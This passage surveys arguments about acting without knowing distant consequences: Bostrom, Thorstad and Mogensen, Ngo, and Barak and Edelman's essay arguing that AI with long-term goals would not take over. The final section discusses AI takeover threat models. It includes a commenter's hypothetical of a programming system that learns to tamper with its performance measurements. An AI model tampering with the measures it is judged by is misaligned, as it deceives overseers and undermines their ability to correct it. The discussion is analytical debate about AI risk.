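Bostrom recommends avoiding hasty and irreversible actions, doing more analysis, and changing one's estimates less than a striking new argument seems to require. People who despair of reaching a stable view about the far future could give more weight to their nearer aims. Bostrom also recommends improving humanity's ability to deliberate wisely. This is a kind of general advantage, but Bostrom would put less emphasis on gaining power than on learning to use it well, because a more powerful civilisation may also do more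 harm.

### Acting without knowing the distant effects

Even small actions can have large distant effects. Someone who stops a driver to ask for directions may change whom the driver meets, and so which people exist in later centuries. *Heuristics for clueless agents* (Thorstad and Mogensen, 2020) examines two problems this raises. If distant effects matter most and nobody can predict them, people may have no basis for choosing anything. If people have to think through all the distant effects, even ordinary decisions will be too demanding.

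Thorstad and Mogensen's solution separates the quality of a choice from the quality of the method used to make it. A person can decide reasonably without finding the best action. They argue that simple rules are often rational for people who are clueless about distant effects, even if the rules ignore those effects.

The strength of this defence depends partly on how clueless people are. Suppose option A is better than option B by 10 units in the near term. In the distant future, one of them will be better by a million units, and each is equally likely to be the better one. If a person's guesses about the distant future are right exactly half the time, following them gains nothing, so the person should choose A. But if the guesses are right 50.01 per cent of the time, the option they favour has an average distant advantage of 0.0002 × 1,000,000, or 200 units, which is 20 times the near-term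 difference. A tiny amount of foresight would therefore outweigh the near-term effects, unless it took too much effort to obtain. But a person has no practical way to tell whether their guesses about distant centuries are right 50.01 per cent of the time or 49.99 per cent.

*Why expect “heuristics” to be robust to unknown unknowns?* objects that rules that work well locally may not work for the far future. It discusses Holden Karnofsky's observation that following common-sense morality often leads to unexpectedly good outcomes, and breaking it to unexpectedly bad ones. Observations like this come from consequences that people have lived to see, so they give little evidence about consequences in a thousand years.

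The objection is strong against the claim that simple rules lead to good distant outcomes. It is weaker against the claim that using them is a reasonable way to decide, because a person may have no better method. Even then, the rules guide people by their nearer effects, and the distant goal doesn't help them choose.

### Steering and choosing a route

In *On Goal-Models*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo distinguishes two ways of pursuing a goal. One is to keep checking and correcting course, as a rocket locked on to a target does. Ngo thinks people can do this when they are close to a goal, as when a chief executive tries to keep a company growing steadily. The other is to choose between plans by how likely each is to succeed. A high school student who wants to run a major company has to start this way, because that position is too far away to steer toward.

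A commenter on the essay questions this example. In the scheme Ngo draws on, selection in the strict sense means trying several options and keeping the best. A dancer can perform six dances for a coach and ask which was best, but the student can try only one or two careers and has to predict how the others would go.

Other people's careers can help the student predict. Someone who wants to be president could compare what past presidents had done before they took office. Those careers are finished, so they show which early steps tended to come before success, although many people who took the same steps never became president. If enough people have already pursued a distant goal, it can guide a choice that nobody could make by searching ahead. This method doesn't work for humanity's far future, which has no earlier cases to compare.

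### Long-term goals in an unpredictable world

Some researchers fear that AI systems with long-term goals of their own could out-plan humanity and take control. In their 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, Barak and Edelman argue that long-term planning would give such systems only a limited advantage. They assume that AI will surpass people in many technical fields, but they think the relevant contest is between an AI with long-term goals and people helped by AIs with short-term goals.

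By a short-term goal they mean one whose result people can judge on its merits, such as a piece of software or the design of a bridge. A strategy for a company's next ten years is long-term, because nobody can judge it with confidence until the company has carried it out. Their argument has four steps:

1. Complex situations become harder to predict the further ahead one looks.
2. Beyond some point, even the best forecaster does no better than a simple rule, as with weather forecasts.
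3. Superior intelligence therefore helps less with long-term strategy than with engineering.
4. People with AI engineers and advisers could match an AI that planned its own long-term strategy.

Barak and Edelman support the third step with test scores from Swedish army entrance examinations. Men who became doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average. Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees scored 0.85 above, and mayors 0.6. They argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent. But in the same data, chief executives' scores rise with the size of the firm, from 0.4 in the smallest group to 0.85 in the largest. Boards and voters also choose leaders for other qualities, and differences between people may reveal little about a system far more capable than any of them.

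Unpredictability also limits detailed long-term plans more than long-term goals. A chess player can't foresee the end of the game, but the player who judges positions better usually wins. Suppose two firms make separate decisions, and one is right 55 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent. The first firm has about a 74 per cent chance of making more correct decisions than the second over 100 attempts, and about a 99 per cent chance over 1,000. An AI could gain a lasting advantage in this way without looking far ahead. People with good AI advisers might match its judgement, so this objection weakens the third step more than the fourth.

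Barak and Edelman also argue that developers will mostly train AI on short tasks. If each step of a task has a 5 per cent chance of leading to a dead end, a system will complete 100 steps only 0.6 per cent of the time, so it will rarely receive a reward to learn from. They see no reason why a system trained on short tasks should develop long-term goals.

In the most detailed reply below the essay, a commenter argues that training on short-term results may not stay short-term. Suppose developers reward a programming system for how well its software performs in the first hour after release. The system may learn to tamper with the measurements. When the developers discover the damage, they may base rewards on later results, which would train the system to pursue results over a longer period. Barak and Edelman's side answers that companies would give each system a separate, clear target and have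 other systems check its work. The commenter doubts that people could settle disputes between systems that understood the work much better than they did.

In 2022 Barak and Edelman wrote that reinforcement learning had very limited success outside games and other simple settings. Developers have since used it widely to train language models, which can now work through much longer programming tasks. This progress doesn't settle the argument about strategy. Because people can test finished software, writing it is a short-term goal by Barak and Edelman's definition, even if it takes days.

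Other results are not direct tests either. The language model that made a million correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi was given the rule for each move. Park and colleagues found that learning became less reliable as tasks grew longer, as Barak and Edelman would expect, but that dividing the tasks into shorter stretches helped. Barak and Edelman suggest imagining a contest between a firm run entirely by AI and one with a human chief executive and AI advisers. A real contest would take years to produce one result, which chance could decide.
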